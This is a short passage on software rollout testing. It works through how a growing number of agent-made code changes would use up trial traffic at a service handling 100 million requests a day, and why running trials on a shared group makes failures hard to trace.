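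Changes from more agents also require more trial traffic. At the service with 100 million requests a day, 1% of traffic is enough for 20 separate trials of 50,000 requests. Testing 50 changes a day separately would take 2.5% of traffic, and testing 150 would take 7.5%, exposing more customers to untested code. If the company ran several trials on the same group instead, a failure would be as hard to trace as one in a large batch.
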